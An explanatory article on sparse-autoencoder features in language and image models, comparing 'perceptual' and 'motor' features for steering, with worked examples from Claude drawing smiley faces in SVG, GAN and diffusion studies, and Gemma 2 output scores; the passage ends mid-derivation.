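# Perceptual and motor features in language models, and which of them steer generation better

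## Features, steering and the two sides of a feature

A feature is a direction in a language model's internal activations that researchers can read or change. Some features, called "perceptual" features, become active when the input relates to a concept, such as a smile or a bridge. Others, called "motor" features, raise the probability that the model will produce the concept's words. Steering means changing a feature's activation during generation to change what the model produces. In October 2025, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar of the AI company Anthropic reported in *Circuits Updates* that motor features had proved more effective for steering than perceptual features.

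The remark is one sentence in a list of open questions, and Anthropic's team asked readers to treat the whole bulletin like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting. It still matters because it goes against common practice. People who steer with features typically choose them by looking at the texts that activate them, as *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) points out. If Tarng, Goel and Kauvar are right, looking at those texts is the wrong way to choose features for steering, or at least not enough.

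### Tokens, the residual stream and logits

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 model that researchers used for much of the early work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For every token in the text so far, the model holds a vector called the residual stream at that position, which contains 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds the update to it. The attention part of a layer brings in information from earlier positions, while the feed-forward part works on each position alone.

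After the last layer the model multiplies the residual stream $x$ by the unembedding, a matrix that holds one vector $u_w$ for every vocabulary token $w$. The result is a score for each token, its logit:

$$\text{logit}(w) = u_w \cdot x$$

The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities: it exponentiates each one and divides by the total. (Most models also rescale $x$ to a standard size just before this step. The formula leaves that out, but it comes back below.)

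Each layer adds to the residual stream, and Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) show in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* how a single added vector affects the output. Adding a vector $v$ to $x$ changes the logit of token $w$ by $u_w \cdot v$, which multiplies the token's probability, before normalization, by $\exp(u_w \cdot v)$. The idea of a motor feature is based on this dot product. The added vector promotes the token if the dot product is positive and suppresses it if the dot product is negative.

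### How a sparse autoencoder reads and writes

A single coordinate of the residual stream seldom corresponds to a concept a person could name. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has coordinates by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network meant to recover those directions. It rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features out of many thousands or millions.

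Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model at the time. The largest had about 34 million features. On an average token fewer than 300 were active, and the sum of those few accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. In their setup, feature $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$, a bias $b_i$ and a decoder vector $d_i$. The encoder computes how active the feature is:

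$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so that a feature is either off or active to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum, with a constant vector $b^{\text{dec}}$:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

A feature has a reading side and a writing side. On the reading side, the encoder vector maps the residual stream to one number. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes the encoder as a probe, a simple detector applied to the model's activations. On the writing side, the decoder vector is added back into the residual stream when the feature is active.

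The training objective does not require the two sides of a feature to be about the same concept. Training minimises the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, plus a penalty on $\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert$ that keeps most features off. This pushes each decoder vector to point towards the activations on which its feature is active. Neither term involves the next token. For example, a feature that is active on every sentence about rivers has to help rebuild the model's state on those sentences, and that state may or may not include a component that makes the model more likely to write "river".

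### Two ways of finding what a feature is about

After training, features have numbers but no names. To name one, researchers usually run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages that activate the feature most. A person or another language model then describes what the passages share. Templeton's team used two public text collections, showed examples from the top 20 passages for each feature, and also sampled at random from bands of weaker activation. Activation-based labels like these describe the reading side of a feature.

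The logit lens looks at the writing side. The name belongs to a method from 2020 that multiplies a model's half-finished internal vectors by the unembedding, as if the model were to stop there and answer. According to Arad and colleagues, Bloom and Lin suggested in 2024 that one could do the same with an SAE's decoder vectors:

$$\ell(f_i) = W_{\text{unembed}}^{\top}\,\text{LN}(d_i)$$

Here $\text{LN}$ is the model's final rescaling step and $W_{\text{unembed}}$ is the unembedding. The output is one score for each vocabulary token, and the feature promotes the tokens with the highest scores. The calculation uses only the weights and doesn't require any text.

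An invented example shows how the two methods can give different results. It uses a residual stream with three coordinates and a vocabulary of four tokens, and omits the rescaling. Features A and B both activate strongly on passages about rivers, so both get the label "rivers". But A's decoder vector is (0.8, 0, 0.6), while B's is (0, 0, 1). The score of "river" under A is 0.8 × 2 + 0 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 1.66. The other scores are calculated the same way.

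| Token | Unembedding vector | Score under A | Score under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | (2, 0, 0.1) | 1.66 | 0.1 |
| lake | (1.5, 0.5, 0) | 1.2 | 0 |
| piano | (0, 2, 0.1) | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| tax | (−1, −1, 0.2) | −0.68 | 0.2 |

The same passages activate features A and B, but A promotes "river" and "lake" while B promotes no particular tokens. B may still be useful, because later layers may use the coordinate it writes to, even though the unembedding gives that coordinate almost no weight. The logit lens misses such indirect effects because it measures only the direct path from a feature's decoder vector to the output. It skips the layers in between, and there are more of them for features earlier in the model.

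### Steering, and why the strength matters

To steer with a feature, a researcher stops the model partway through its computation, changes the feature's activation, decodes, and lets the remaining layers continue with the altered vector. The published recipes differ in their details. Templeton and colleagues clamp the feature: they fix its activation at a chosen value $c$ whatever the text says, at every token position. They also keep the part of $x$ that the SAE failed to rebuild, so the change comes to

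$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

Arad's group adds to the activation instead:

$$\tilde{a}_i = a_i + s \cdot a_{\max}, \qquad x' = W_{\text{dec}}\,\tilde{a} + b^{\text{dec}}$$

In this version, $a$ is the list of feature activations, $s$ is the steering factor and $a_{\max}$ is the activation of the most active feature on the prompt. The formula omits the SAE's reconstruction error, so the model runs on a slightly inaccurate copy of its own activations even when $s$ is zero. Strengths from different papers are also not comparable, because their units differ. A strength of 10 at Anthropic means ten times the steered feature's highest activation on the SAE's training data, while a factor of 10 in Arad's formula means ten times the activation of the most active feature on the prompt.

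Both recipes add a multiple of $d_i$ to the model's activations, and this matters more for the claim about motor features than how the recipes differ. The encoder vector only measures how active the feature already is, and when the feature is off, clamping adds $c\,d_i$. So the usual procedure picks a feature for what its encoder responds to and then steers with its decoder. Whether that works depends on how closely the feature's encoder and decoder match.

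The example above partly explains why strength has to fall within a certain range. Suppose that on a neutral prompt "piano" is the most likely next token and "river" is 8 logits lower, or about 3,000 times less likely. Each unit of feature A shifts the difference by 1.6 logits in favor of "river". At strength 1 "river" is still about 600 times less likely, and a reader would notice no change in the output. At strength 5 the two tokens are equally likely, and at strength 10 "river" is about 3,000 times more likely than "piano".

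At that point "river" gets the highest score at every position, whatever the context. The model's internal rescaling makes this worse by bringing the vector back to a standard size. When the added part is much longer than the original $x$, the rescaled vector is almost pure $d_i$ and keeps very little information about the sentence so far, so the model computes nearly the same answer at every position. Real models have non-linear layers between the intervention and the output, so the numbers never work out this neatly, but researchers see the same pattern. Templeton's team found that strengths around ±100 typically reduced Claude 3 Sonnet to nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

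They also found that activations within a feature's ordinary range were usually too weak to have interesting effects. They suspect this is because a feature normally activates alongside several related ones, whereas steering changes only that feature and has to compensate for the others. They mostly used steering strengths between −10 and 10, and the strength needed varied by feature.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

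The best-known case of steering with an SAE feature comes from the same work on Claude 3 Sonnet. On the reading side, one of the SAE's 34 million features activated on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and essentially all of its strongest activations were on references to the bridge. It was also, on average, the most active feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in each of several languages. It responded to pictures of the bridge too, although the SAE was trained only on text.

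The researchers then clamped the feature to ten times its maximum activation. The model's reply to a question about itself was that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic put a steered version online for 24 hours, and *Golden Gate Claude* lists some of its replies. They include a recommendation to spend ten dollars on the toll for driving across the bridge, and a love story about a car that longed to cross it on a foggy day.

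Here a label based on the reading side predicted the effect of the writing side. The researchers note that they had named the feature only from contexts in which it was active, and steered in contexts where it was not. They likewise studied the reading side first for a feature that responds to errors in computer code. They showed that it was active on misspelled variable names, division by zero and similar bugs, and noted that this did not establish any effect on the model's behaviour. They then clamped the feature. At three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for code that had no error, and at minus five times, it gave the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.

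The four features that opened the study, including the bridge, were chosen because they were straightforward to interpret, and the paper does not present them as typical. According to its appendix, examples of activating text do not establish a causal link to behaviour, and a feature could in principle respond consistently to something yet have no function. On two prompts, the team compared how active each feature was with how much the output changed when its activation was set to zero (ablation), and found a correlation of 0.12. Two prompts are very little evidence, and removing a feature is not the same as amplifying it, but the result does not support the assumption that the most active feature is the most influential.

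A label taken from a feature's strongest activations describes the extreme cases, so "Golden Gate Bridge" may overstate how specific this feature is. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that most of the time when the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. This is compatible with the paper if weak activations far outnumber strong ones, since the paper reports that weaker activations also cover other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments.

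### Perceptual features, motor features and their other names

A perceptual feature activates on input tokens related to a concept. A motor feature has output weights that promote the concept's tokens. Below, "input-side" means perceptual and "output-side" means motor. The terms "perceptual" and "motor" come from neuroscience, and Tarng and colleagues use "motor neuron" for SAE features too, although these are not neurons.

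One definition is about the encoder and the other is about the decoder, so a single feature can satisfy both or neither. A motor feature also has activating texts, which can be informative. Anthropic's researchers call such features "say X" features, and they describe a "say smile" feature as active on the tokens that most often come before "smile". Someone who reads only the activating passages has to notice what comes next in each one, and could easily choose a label about the earlier words instead.

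Gurnee and colleagues' work on how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text shows a clear chain from perception to action. Their features come from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE. Some features track the number of characters in the current line, and others track the width of the previous line. Together these activate features for the distance to the line's limit, which combine with features for the planned next word to activate "predict newline" features. The character-count features represent line length but are not themselves an instruction to break the line.

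Arad, Mueller and Belinkov use the terms "input features" and "output features" more narrowly than the names suggest. An input feature must have logit-lens tokens that match the tokens which activate it. Feature B in the invented example, which responds to rivers and promotes nothing, is perceptual in the Anthropic sense but would not count as an input feature in theirs. A feature that activates on "river" and has "river" at the top of its logit lens does count as an input feature, even though it also has the output weights that define a motor feature. To identify output features, they amplify each feature on a neutral prompt and check whether its logit-lens tokens become more probable in the model's actual output, rather than relying on the weights alone. The term "output feature" comes from Paulo and colleagues, who used it in 2024 for features whose effect on the output is easy to explain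 in ordinary language, which is a looser requirement.

"Prediction neuron" is an older term for a unit of the model itself. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) defines it by the neuron's effects on the vocabulary, which are calculated by multiplying its output weights by the unembedding. A prediction neuron raises the scores of a coherent set of tokens and has little effect on most others, so the distribution of effects has a heavy tail on the positive side (high kurtosis and positive skew). Suppression neurons have the heavy tail on the negative side. Partition neurons shift most of the vocabulary, raising the scores of one part and lowering those of the other. The definition doesn't require the neuron to stay silent on the same words in the input, and it doesn't require an experiment on the model's output, so it is closer to the Anthropic definition of a motor feature than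 to Arad's output feature.

These differences affect what a result can show. A finding that output features steer well by Arad's definition would be partly built into the selection, because those features were chosen after amplifying them had already been shown once to raise the right tokens. A finding that features with the right output weights steer well would be more informative, since the weights can be read without running the model.

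### Earlier work on neurons

The distinction is older than SAEs. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, applied it to the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers. Leaving out biases, such a layer computes

$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

This has the same form as the SAE equations. The vector $k_i$, which they call a key, determines when neuron $i$ is active, and the vector $v_i$, its value, is what the neuron adds to the residual stream. An SAE reconstructs its input, while a feed-forward layer computes something new to add to its input, so a neuron's value is even less likely to resemble its key.

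The researchers studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. Graduate students looked at the 25 text fragments that most activated each of 160 sampled keys, and found at least one recurring pattern for every key. These patterns were mostly shared words in the lower layers and shared topics in the upper ones. For each neuron, the team also took the token that its value promoted most and checked whether that token came next after the fragment that most activated its key. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. From layer 11 upwards, agreement rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess.

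Agreement in the upper layers was thousands of times better than chance, so the reading and writing sides of a neuron are related, but it was absent for more than 96% of neurons. The test is strict because it requires an exact match with a single next word. The authors add that the lower layers may represent things in a way that the unembedding cannot translate, in which case the near-zero agreement there is little evidence about what the values do.

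In 2022, Geva and colleagues focused on the writing side. Annotators looked at the 30 tokens that each sampled value vector promoted most. In GPT-2 they could assign 37% of these tokens to a recognisable concept, against 16% for random vectors. One vector, for example, promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi". Geva and colleagues then increased the weight of 10 value vectors in GPT-2, which cut the toxicity of its output by almost half. This was steering before SAEs came into use, and it was already based on the writing side. They reasoned that if a value vector promotes a concept, increasing its weight should bring more of that concept into the text.

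Arad and colleagues describe features in earlier layers as mainly detecting patterns in the input, and features in later layers as more likely to drive the output. They cite 2024 work by Lad and others as consistent with this view.

SAE features differ from these neurons. In the smallest of the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs, 82% of the features examined had no neuron in any earlier layer whose activity correlated with theirs above 0.3. Still, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) returns to keys and values and treats the value vectors as features, which requires no SAE training.

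## Drawing faces in code: smiles and frowns in Claude

Tarng and colleagues made their remark about motor features at the end of a set of experiments on drawings, which Claude can make by writing code. They wanted to know whether Claude's features respond to what a picture shows when the picture exists only as text, and whether changing those features changes the picture. Drawings are a useful test of the claim about steering because the model has to draw a smile with shapes and numbers. When it writes about a smile, it normally uses the word "smile", so a feature that promotes that word has an obvious advantage.

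The drawings came in two formats. ASCII art arranges keyboard characters into a picture, such as a face with an @ for each eye. SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics) is a code format that lists shapes with their positions, sizes and colours. A browser paints the shapes in list order, so later ones cover earlier ones.

### What the features recognise

The researchers had Claude generate smiley faces in both formats and deleted every comment that could reveal what the code depicted. They then used an SAE on a middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku to see which features activated. One feature activated on the eyes in both drawings and on prose about eyes in several languages, so it doesn't depend on the word "eye" or on any one symbol.

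The feature depends on what comes before the eyes. An @ alone doesn't activate it. In the ASCII drawing, the top two lines of the head (an underscore, and slashes for the forehead) were enough context. In the SVG, a single circle for the face was enough. When the researchers gave the model the full face, including the yellow fill, but moved the eyes above the rest of it, the activations disappeared. This is probably because the model processes the drawing in order, and no part of the face came before the eyes.

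The team then studied a more complex SVG of a dog in a newer model, the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has not yet been trained to be an assistant. They found features for many body parts, and the ones for eyes, mouth and nose also activated on the ASCII face. When they rearranged the four lines of code for the dog's eyes, only the circle they moved to the top, above the torso, lost its activation. Changing colour or radius made little difference. The authors describe the Haiku features as equally robust, although they also list the colour of the circles among the cues that affected the Haiku eye feature. Colour may change the strength of the activation without switching it off, but they give no activation values.

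Claude had produced the earlier drawings, but a dog drawn by a person gave similar results, which suggests that the features do not only suit Claude's own way of drawing. The human drawing also gives the clearest evidence about the order of the code. In the smiley, moving the eyes before a filled face in the code also hides them, because the browser paints the face over them. In the human drawing, the artist had put the circle for the nose before the eyes, and no nose feature activated on it until the researchers moved it after them. The nose was presumably visible in the original picture, so a viewer would have recognised it even though no nose feature activated.

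Some features also activated on the wrong shapes. The eye feature activated on the dog's ears and nose. A "mouth and lips" feature was correctly most active on the dog's left jowl, and only briefly active on the tail, stopping where the tail's path data began. But when the researchers moved the mouth and tail away from the eyes in the code, the feature was most active on the dog's red collar, a rounded rectangle, and stayed active through to the bell. The researchers compare this to pareidolia, the human tendency to see faces in things like clouds. They leave open whether the collar's shape or its closeness to the eyes was responsible. In either case, the feature responds to what a shape could be at that point in the code, even if the shape turns out to be something else.

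Motor features were active in the drawings too. In the code for a pelican riding a bicycle, a popular informal test of how well a model can draw, the team found features for wheels, feet and tail on the corresponding parts, along with motor features for "bird" that activated only very weakly. On the ASCII face, a "say smile" feature activated just before the mouth, so this feature can be active before a drawing of a smile as well as before the word.

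### Steering the drawing

The authors point out that a feature that recognises smiles can't necessarily make the model draw one, so they tested control separately. They gave the Sonnet 4.5 base model an instruction to make a simple SVG in a similar style to an example, followed by the code for a smiley face. The code had no comments or labels, only four shapes on a 100-by-100-unit canvas.

| Shape | Position and size | What it depicts |
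|---|---|---|
| Yellow circle with a black outline | Centre (50, 50), radius 45 | Head |
| Black circle | Centre (35, 40), radius 5 | Left eye |
| Black circle | Centre (65, 40), radius 5 | Right eye |
| Black line | M 30 60 Q 50 80 70 60 | Mouth |

At steering strength 0, the model copied the face almost exactly, with the mouth slightly lower. When the researchers steered negatively on a "say smile" feature, the model drew a frowning face. The same feature also produced a frown from the ASCII smiley. Halfway between the default smile and the frown, the SVG face had a straight mouth. The researchers report that motor features often gave gradual transitions like this one.

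Positive steering added details to the face. A "say cat" feature produced ears, whiskers and a muzzle, and a "say wrinkles" feature produced wrinkles. The drawings kept the example's bold colours and round shapes. In *Visual Features Across Modalities*, a blog post about the work, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes other versions of the same smiley: a pink unicorn with a triangular yellow horn, a brown owl with large round eyes, and an orange lion. Steering towards "eye" turned the whole head into a single eye, a white circle with a large black pupil.

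The frown is more surprising than the cat. In a standard SAE, a feature's activation is never negative, so training doesn't define what a negative amount of "say smile" means. If the feature only marked the presence of a smile, subtracting it might have removed the mouth or given it an arbitrary shape. On these faces, the direction behaved more like a scale from frown to smile.

### The curve of the mouth

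A worked version of the mouth shows what the model had to change. The mouth is a quadratic Bézier curve, which three points determine. In the code M 30 60 Q 50 80 70 60, the letter M moves the pen to the first corner of the mouth, $P_0 = (30, 60)$. The letter Q draws a curve to the other corner, $P_2 = (70, 60)$, bending towards a control point, $P_1 = (50, 80)$, without reaching it. As $t$ runs from 0 to 1, the curve passes through

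$$B(t) = (1-t)^2 P_0 + 2t(1-t)\,P_1 + t^2 P_2$$

At the midpoint, where $t = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the vertical coordinate is

$$y = \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 60 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 80 + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 60 = 70$$

SVG measures $y$ downwards from the top of the image. The midpoint at 70 is therefore lower on the screen than the corners at 60, and the mouth is a smile. If the corners stay where they are and the control point moves to height $c$, the curve becomes

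$$y(t) = 60 + 2t(1-t)(c - 60)$$

The factor $2t(1-t)$ is positive everywhere between the corners, so the sign of $c - 60$ decides which way the mouth bends.

| Path | Control point's y | Midpoint's y | Mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| M 30 60 Q 50 80 70 60 | 80 | 70 | Smile |
| M 30 60 Q 50 60 70 60 | 60 | 60 | Straight |
| M 30 60 Q 50 40 70 60 | 40 | 50 | Frown |

Only the first path comes from the experiment, where it was part of the prompt. The other two illustrate the geometry and are not Claude's output. A model could draw a frown in other ways, such as by moving the corners down past the control point.

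In this illustration, the code for a smile differs from the code for a frown by one number, which is not among the tokens that make "say smile" a motor feature. Negative steering makes the word "smile" less likely along the direct path to the output, but the smiley's code doesn't contain that word.

The steering vector could, in principle, raise the logit of a number such as "40" through the direct path. But the direct path ignores context, so apart from the final rescaling it would raise "40" by the same amount at every position in the code, including the positions for the eyes. No number produces a frown by itself either. A control point at y = 40 gives a frown if the corners of the mouth are at y = 60, but a smile if they are at y = 20. To write a suitable number, the model has to combine the steering with the corners it has already written, and only the layers after the intervention can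 do that.

So the feature cannot work only by directly promoting its tokens. The steered model might have written a comment like "cat face" in its code and then drawn what the comment described, though the authors don't discuss this possibility. Even then, later computation would have to turn the word into shapes. The output weights helped identify features that worked, but they don't explain how those features changed the drawing. That must depend on indirect effects through later layers.

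### How much the drawings show about motor features

The steered faces are good evidence that some features can change a drawing in a specific and meaningful way, but much weaker evidence that motor features do this better than perceptual ones.

One reason is that the researchers found the features by looking for activations on plain sentences about a smile, an eye or a cat, so even the motor features that worked were selected by the text that activated them. A "say smile" feature can pass such a test without being perceptual, since it activates on the words that lead up to "smile". But the search would have missed any motor feature that is seldom active on such sentences. At most, the researchers compared motor and perceptual features within this selected group. Their own summary is that many features which activate on descriptions of a concept can also generate pictures of it, which is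 more a claim that the two roles overlap than a comparison of which steers better.

The authors make the comparison in one sentence and don't report how many features of each kind they tried, how they judged success, or what steering strengths they used. Templeton's team found that features differ in how much steering they need, so a perceptual feature that had no visible effect might have worked at a higher strength, and one that led to broken code might have worked at a lower one. The post also doesn't show any failed attempts with perceptual features, so readers can't tell whether those features did nothing, damaged the drawing, or changed it in an unintended way.

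A fair test would take several features of each kind for the same concepts, try each at a range of strengths, and have judges rate the drawings without knowing which feature produced them. No such follow-up on Claude's drawings seems to have appeared by October 2026, so the remark about motor features remains an experienced team's impression. The authors, who presented all of this as preliminary, also want to know which properties mark the features that are valuable for steering, and whether a method could find them automatically. They leave open whether features for abstract qualities such as artistic style would steer drawings at all.

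### Image generators without a vocabulary

Claude draws with tokens, so researchers can use the logit lens to list the words that a feature promotes, even if those words never appear in the drawing. A generator that outputs pixels has no vocabulary or unembedding, so the logit lens can't be used on it. To find out how a feature affects that generator's images, researchers have to change the feature and look at the result.

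To interpret a feature in a language model, researchers can examine the text that came before an activation, but with an image generator they usually collect images the model made while the feature was active. Because those images are outputs, a feature that is active wherever trees appear might help draw them, or might only respond to what other parts of the network have already determined.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, separated these possibilities well before SAEs came into use. They studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Their generators made churches, bedrooms and other scenes, and their features were single channels of a layer, which they call units. To measure what a unit detects, they had another model label the objects in each generated image and calculated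 the overlap with the region where the unit was active:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area where the unit is active and the object is present}}{\text{area where either is the case}}$$

One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with an overlap of 0.34. A high overlap does not show that a unit causes the object, so the researchers also forced sets of units on and off. They defined the causal effect of a set $U$ on a class of object $c$ as

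$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{on}})] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{off}})]$$

where $s_c$ marks the parts of the image that show the object, $x_{\text{on}}$ is the image with the units at a fixed high value, and $x_{\text{off}}$ is the image with the units at zero. Their search for the most effective set began with the overlap scores and then adjusted the choice of units to increase $\delta$. In other words, they used detection as a first guess and effect as the criterion.

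Turning off 20 of a layer's 512 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows from conference rooms, depending on which 20 were turned off. Tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Forcing 20 door units on added doors to buildings, in a size and style that fitted each building, but not to trees or the sky. As with Claude's faces, the later layers turned the same intervention into different details depending on the surroundings.

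In another of their experiments, activating images alone were a good enough guide to which units to turn off. People looked at the ten images that most activated each unit and picked out 20 units whose images had visible defects, which took about ten minutes. Turning those units off improved the generator's Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14 (lower is better). Turning off 20 random units left it at 43.17. The experiment tested removing units, not amplifying them.

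Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, carried out a direct comparison with SAEs. They trained them on SDXL Turbo, a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise from a random start, in this case in one to four steps. Each SAE had 5,120 features and covered one of four blocks of the network. For the block that mainly affects composition, the researchers had GPT-4o, a model that can process images, write a caption for each feature from images with different levels of activation. They then gave SDXL Turbo an empty prompt, turned off every other feature in the block and switched on the one they were testing:

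$$D_{\text{out}} = D_{\text{in}} + \gamma\, k\, \mu\, d$$

Here $D_{\text{in}}$ is the vector entering the block at each image position, $d$ is the feature's decoder vector, $\mu$ is its average activation when active, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The factor $k$ is the number of features the SAE normally allows at one position, and it compensates for the features the researchers turned off.

They compared captions with images using CLIP, a model that places text and pictures in a common space and scores how close they are.

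| What they compared with the caption | Mean CLIP similarity |
|---|---|
| Random images | 0.12 |
| Images drawn by switching the feature on | 0.19 |
| Images that strongly activate the feature | 0.21 |
| Images generated from the caption itself | 0.25 |

GPT-4o's captions fitted the images that the feature drew almost as well as they fitted the activating images, although GPT-4o had not seen the drawn images. Measured from the random baseline, the drawn images' similarity to the captions was 78% of the activating images' similarity. For this block, a description of what activates a feature is usually also a good description of what the feature draws.

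The other blocks were different, even though the images that strongly activate a feature resemble one another to about the same degree in all four, with an average similarity of 0.70 to 0.76, compared with 0.57 for random images. Judged by those images alone, the blocks look about equally interpretable. But in the block that adds local detail, switching a feature on with an empty prompt gave abstract pictures not visibly related to its activating images. Those features may need a suitable scene to work on. When Surkov and colleagues strengthened or weakened nine of them in an image that already activated them, six had the expected effect, including those for party decorations, collars and the buttons on a suit. In the middle block, activating images were specific enough to interpret, for example the lower right part of faces, but most interventions barely changed the picture. The team calculated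 caption scores only for the composition block because GPT-4o's captions for the others were unsatisfactory, so the close match in the table comes from the block where a match was most likely.

An average can also hide features that fail. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, scored each of the 65,536 features of an SAE on CLIP's image encoder for interpretability and steerability. The encoder supplied a language model with its image input, so the output was text rather than pixels. They assigned each feature the concept that best fitted its activations and used the closeness of the fit as the interpretability score. To score steerability, they gave the model a blank white image, set the feature to a fixed value, asked what the image showed, and measured how close the one-word answer was to the assigned concept.

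| | Steers well | Steers poorly |
|---|---|---|
| **Interpretable** | 18.84% | 19.87% |
| **Not interpretable** | 25.03% | 36.26% |

About 49% of the interpretable features steered well, compared with 41% of the others, though the exact shares depend on the average scores used as dividing lines. A feature with a clear set of activating images was only slightly more likely to control the answer. Because the link is so weak, it makes sense to use both kinds of evidence when describing a feature. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, 2026) reports the best explanations from a method that combines activating images with the results of interventions.

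The most recent work on image generators gives more support to choosing features by what activates them. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked with diffusion transformers, a newer type of image generator. For each SAE feature, they took the 64 image patches that activated it most and averaged their embeddings from SigLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP. Given a request such as "red dress", they picked the feature whose average was closest to the text's embedding, without considering the feature's effect on images. They then added its decoder vector to the part of the image that showed the dress.

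They tested this on 1,000 edits and compared it with a method that has much more information, because it generates the target image first and steers with the full difference between the two sets of activations. With the best SAEs, the single feature achieved 78% to 86% of that method's gain, depending on the generator. The results depended heavily on how they matched text to patches. On SANA-Sprint, one of the generators, the average gain over all SAEs was 56% of the reference method's gain when they searched for "red dress" directly, and 79% when they first subtracted the text vector for "dress" so that the search favoured redness over dresses in general. Some of the poor steering that people attribute to perceptual features may therefore come from choosing the wrong perceptual feature.

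These percentages are probably optimistic, because the researchers kept the highest-scoring strength for every edit and used SigLIP 2 both to select the features and to score the results. Their main results also don't include a random feature for comparison, which might have scored higher too if its strength had been chosen the same way. Better matching did not consistently protect the rest of the image. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because they chose features by what activates them, while the side effects depend on what the decoder vector writes. They did not try choosing features by what they draw, so the experiment shows that choosing them by the images that activate them can find usable features, but not whether choosing by output would have found better ones.

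## Scoring features by input and by output in Gemma 2

For text, Arad and colleagues tested whether a feature's effect on the output is a good basis for choosing it for steering. They derived an input score and an output score from their definitions of input and output features, and calculated both for several thousand features. They then steered with the features and checked whether the output score predicted which ones worked.

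The researchers studied two versions of Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google, with about 2 and 9 billion parameters (2B and 9B). They used the SAEs with about 16,000 features each from Gemma Scope, a public collection that covers the residual stream at every layer of both models. They sampled 100 features at random per layer, for a total of 2,600 across the 26 layers of the 2B model and 4,200 across the 42 layers of the 9B model. An output score takes about six seconds to compute on one graphics card, so scoring every feature in a single layer would have taken about 27 hours.

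### How the two scores work

Both scores use the same list of tokens, $L$. To build it, the researchers apply the logit lens to a feature's decoder vector and keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens. They treat this list as an accurate description of the feature's role. Several of the 20 tokens are often variants of one word. For example, the top five for a feature about hair are "hair" and "hairs" with and without a capital letter or a leading space.

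For the input score, they took activating sentences from Neuronpedia, a website that stores such examples for published SAEs. They used between 20 and 100 sentences per feature and noted the token in each sentence on which the feature was most active. If $T$ is the collection of those tokens, the score is the share of them that appear in $L$:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L\}|}{|T|}$$

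Suppose a feature is most active on some spelling of "primary" in 37 of 45 sentences, and $L$ contains those spellings. Its input score is 37/45, or 0.822. (The paper calls $T$ a set, but the scores it reports only work out if a token counts once for every sentence in which it was the most active one.)

A perceptual feature can have a low input score because the tokens that activate it vary. A feature for passages about rivers might be most active on "bank" in one sentence and on "Danube" in the next, so a list of 20 tokens would include few of the ones that activate it.

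For the output score, the researchers run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and record the probability of every possible next token. They then run it again while amplifying the feature with a steering factor of 10. In each run they look for the token from $L$ that the model ranks highest, $\ell^*$. They note its rank $r$ in the whole vocabulary $V$, where 1 is the most probable token, and its probability $p$. Then they weight the probability by the rank and subtract the unsteered value from the steered one:

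$$P(M) = \left(1 - \frac{r(\ell^*)}{|V|}\right) p(\ell^*)$$

$$S_{\text{out}} = P(M_{\text{steered}}) - P(M_{\text{unsteered}})$$

### An output score by hand

Gemma 2's vocabulary has 256,128 tokens, according to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026). The ranks and probabilities in this example are invented, but they give a score close to the one Arad's group reports for its hair feature.

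| | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked token from $L$ | hair | hair |
| Rank | 3,000 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.00001 | 0.81 |
| Rank weight, $1 - r/\lvert V\rvert$ | 0.98829 | 0.999996 |
| Weighted probability | 0.0000099 | 0.8099968 |

The output score is 0.8099968 − 0.0000099, or about 0.80999. The plain probability of "hair" after steering was 0.81, so the rank weight and the subtraction together changed the result by about one part in 60,000.

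The rank weight has almost no effect for any other feature either. If a token has rank $r$, then at least $r$ tokens, including itself, are as probable as it is or more so. Probabilities add up to 1, so $p$ can be at most $1/r$. The weight lowers the probability by $p \cdot r/|V|$, and therefore by at most

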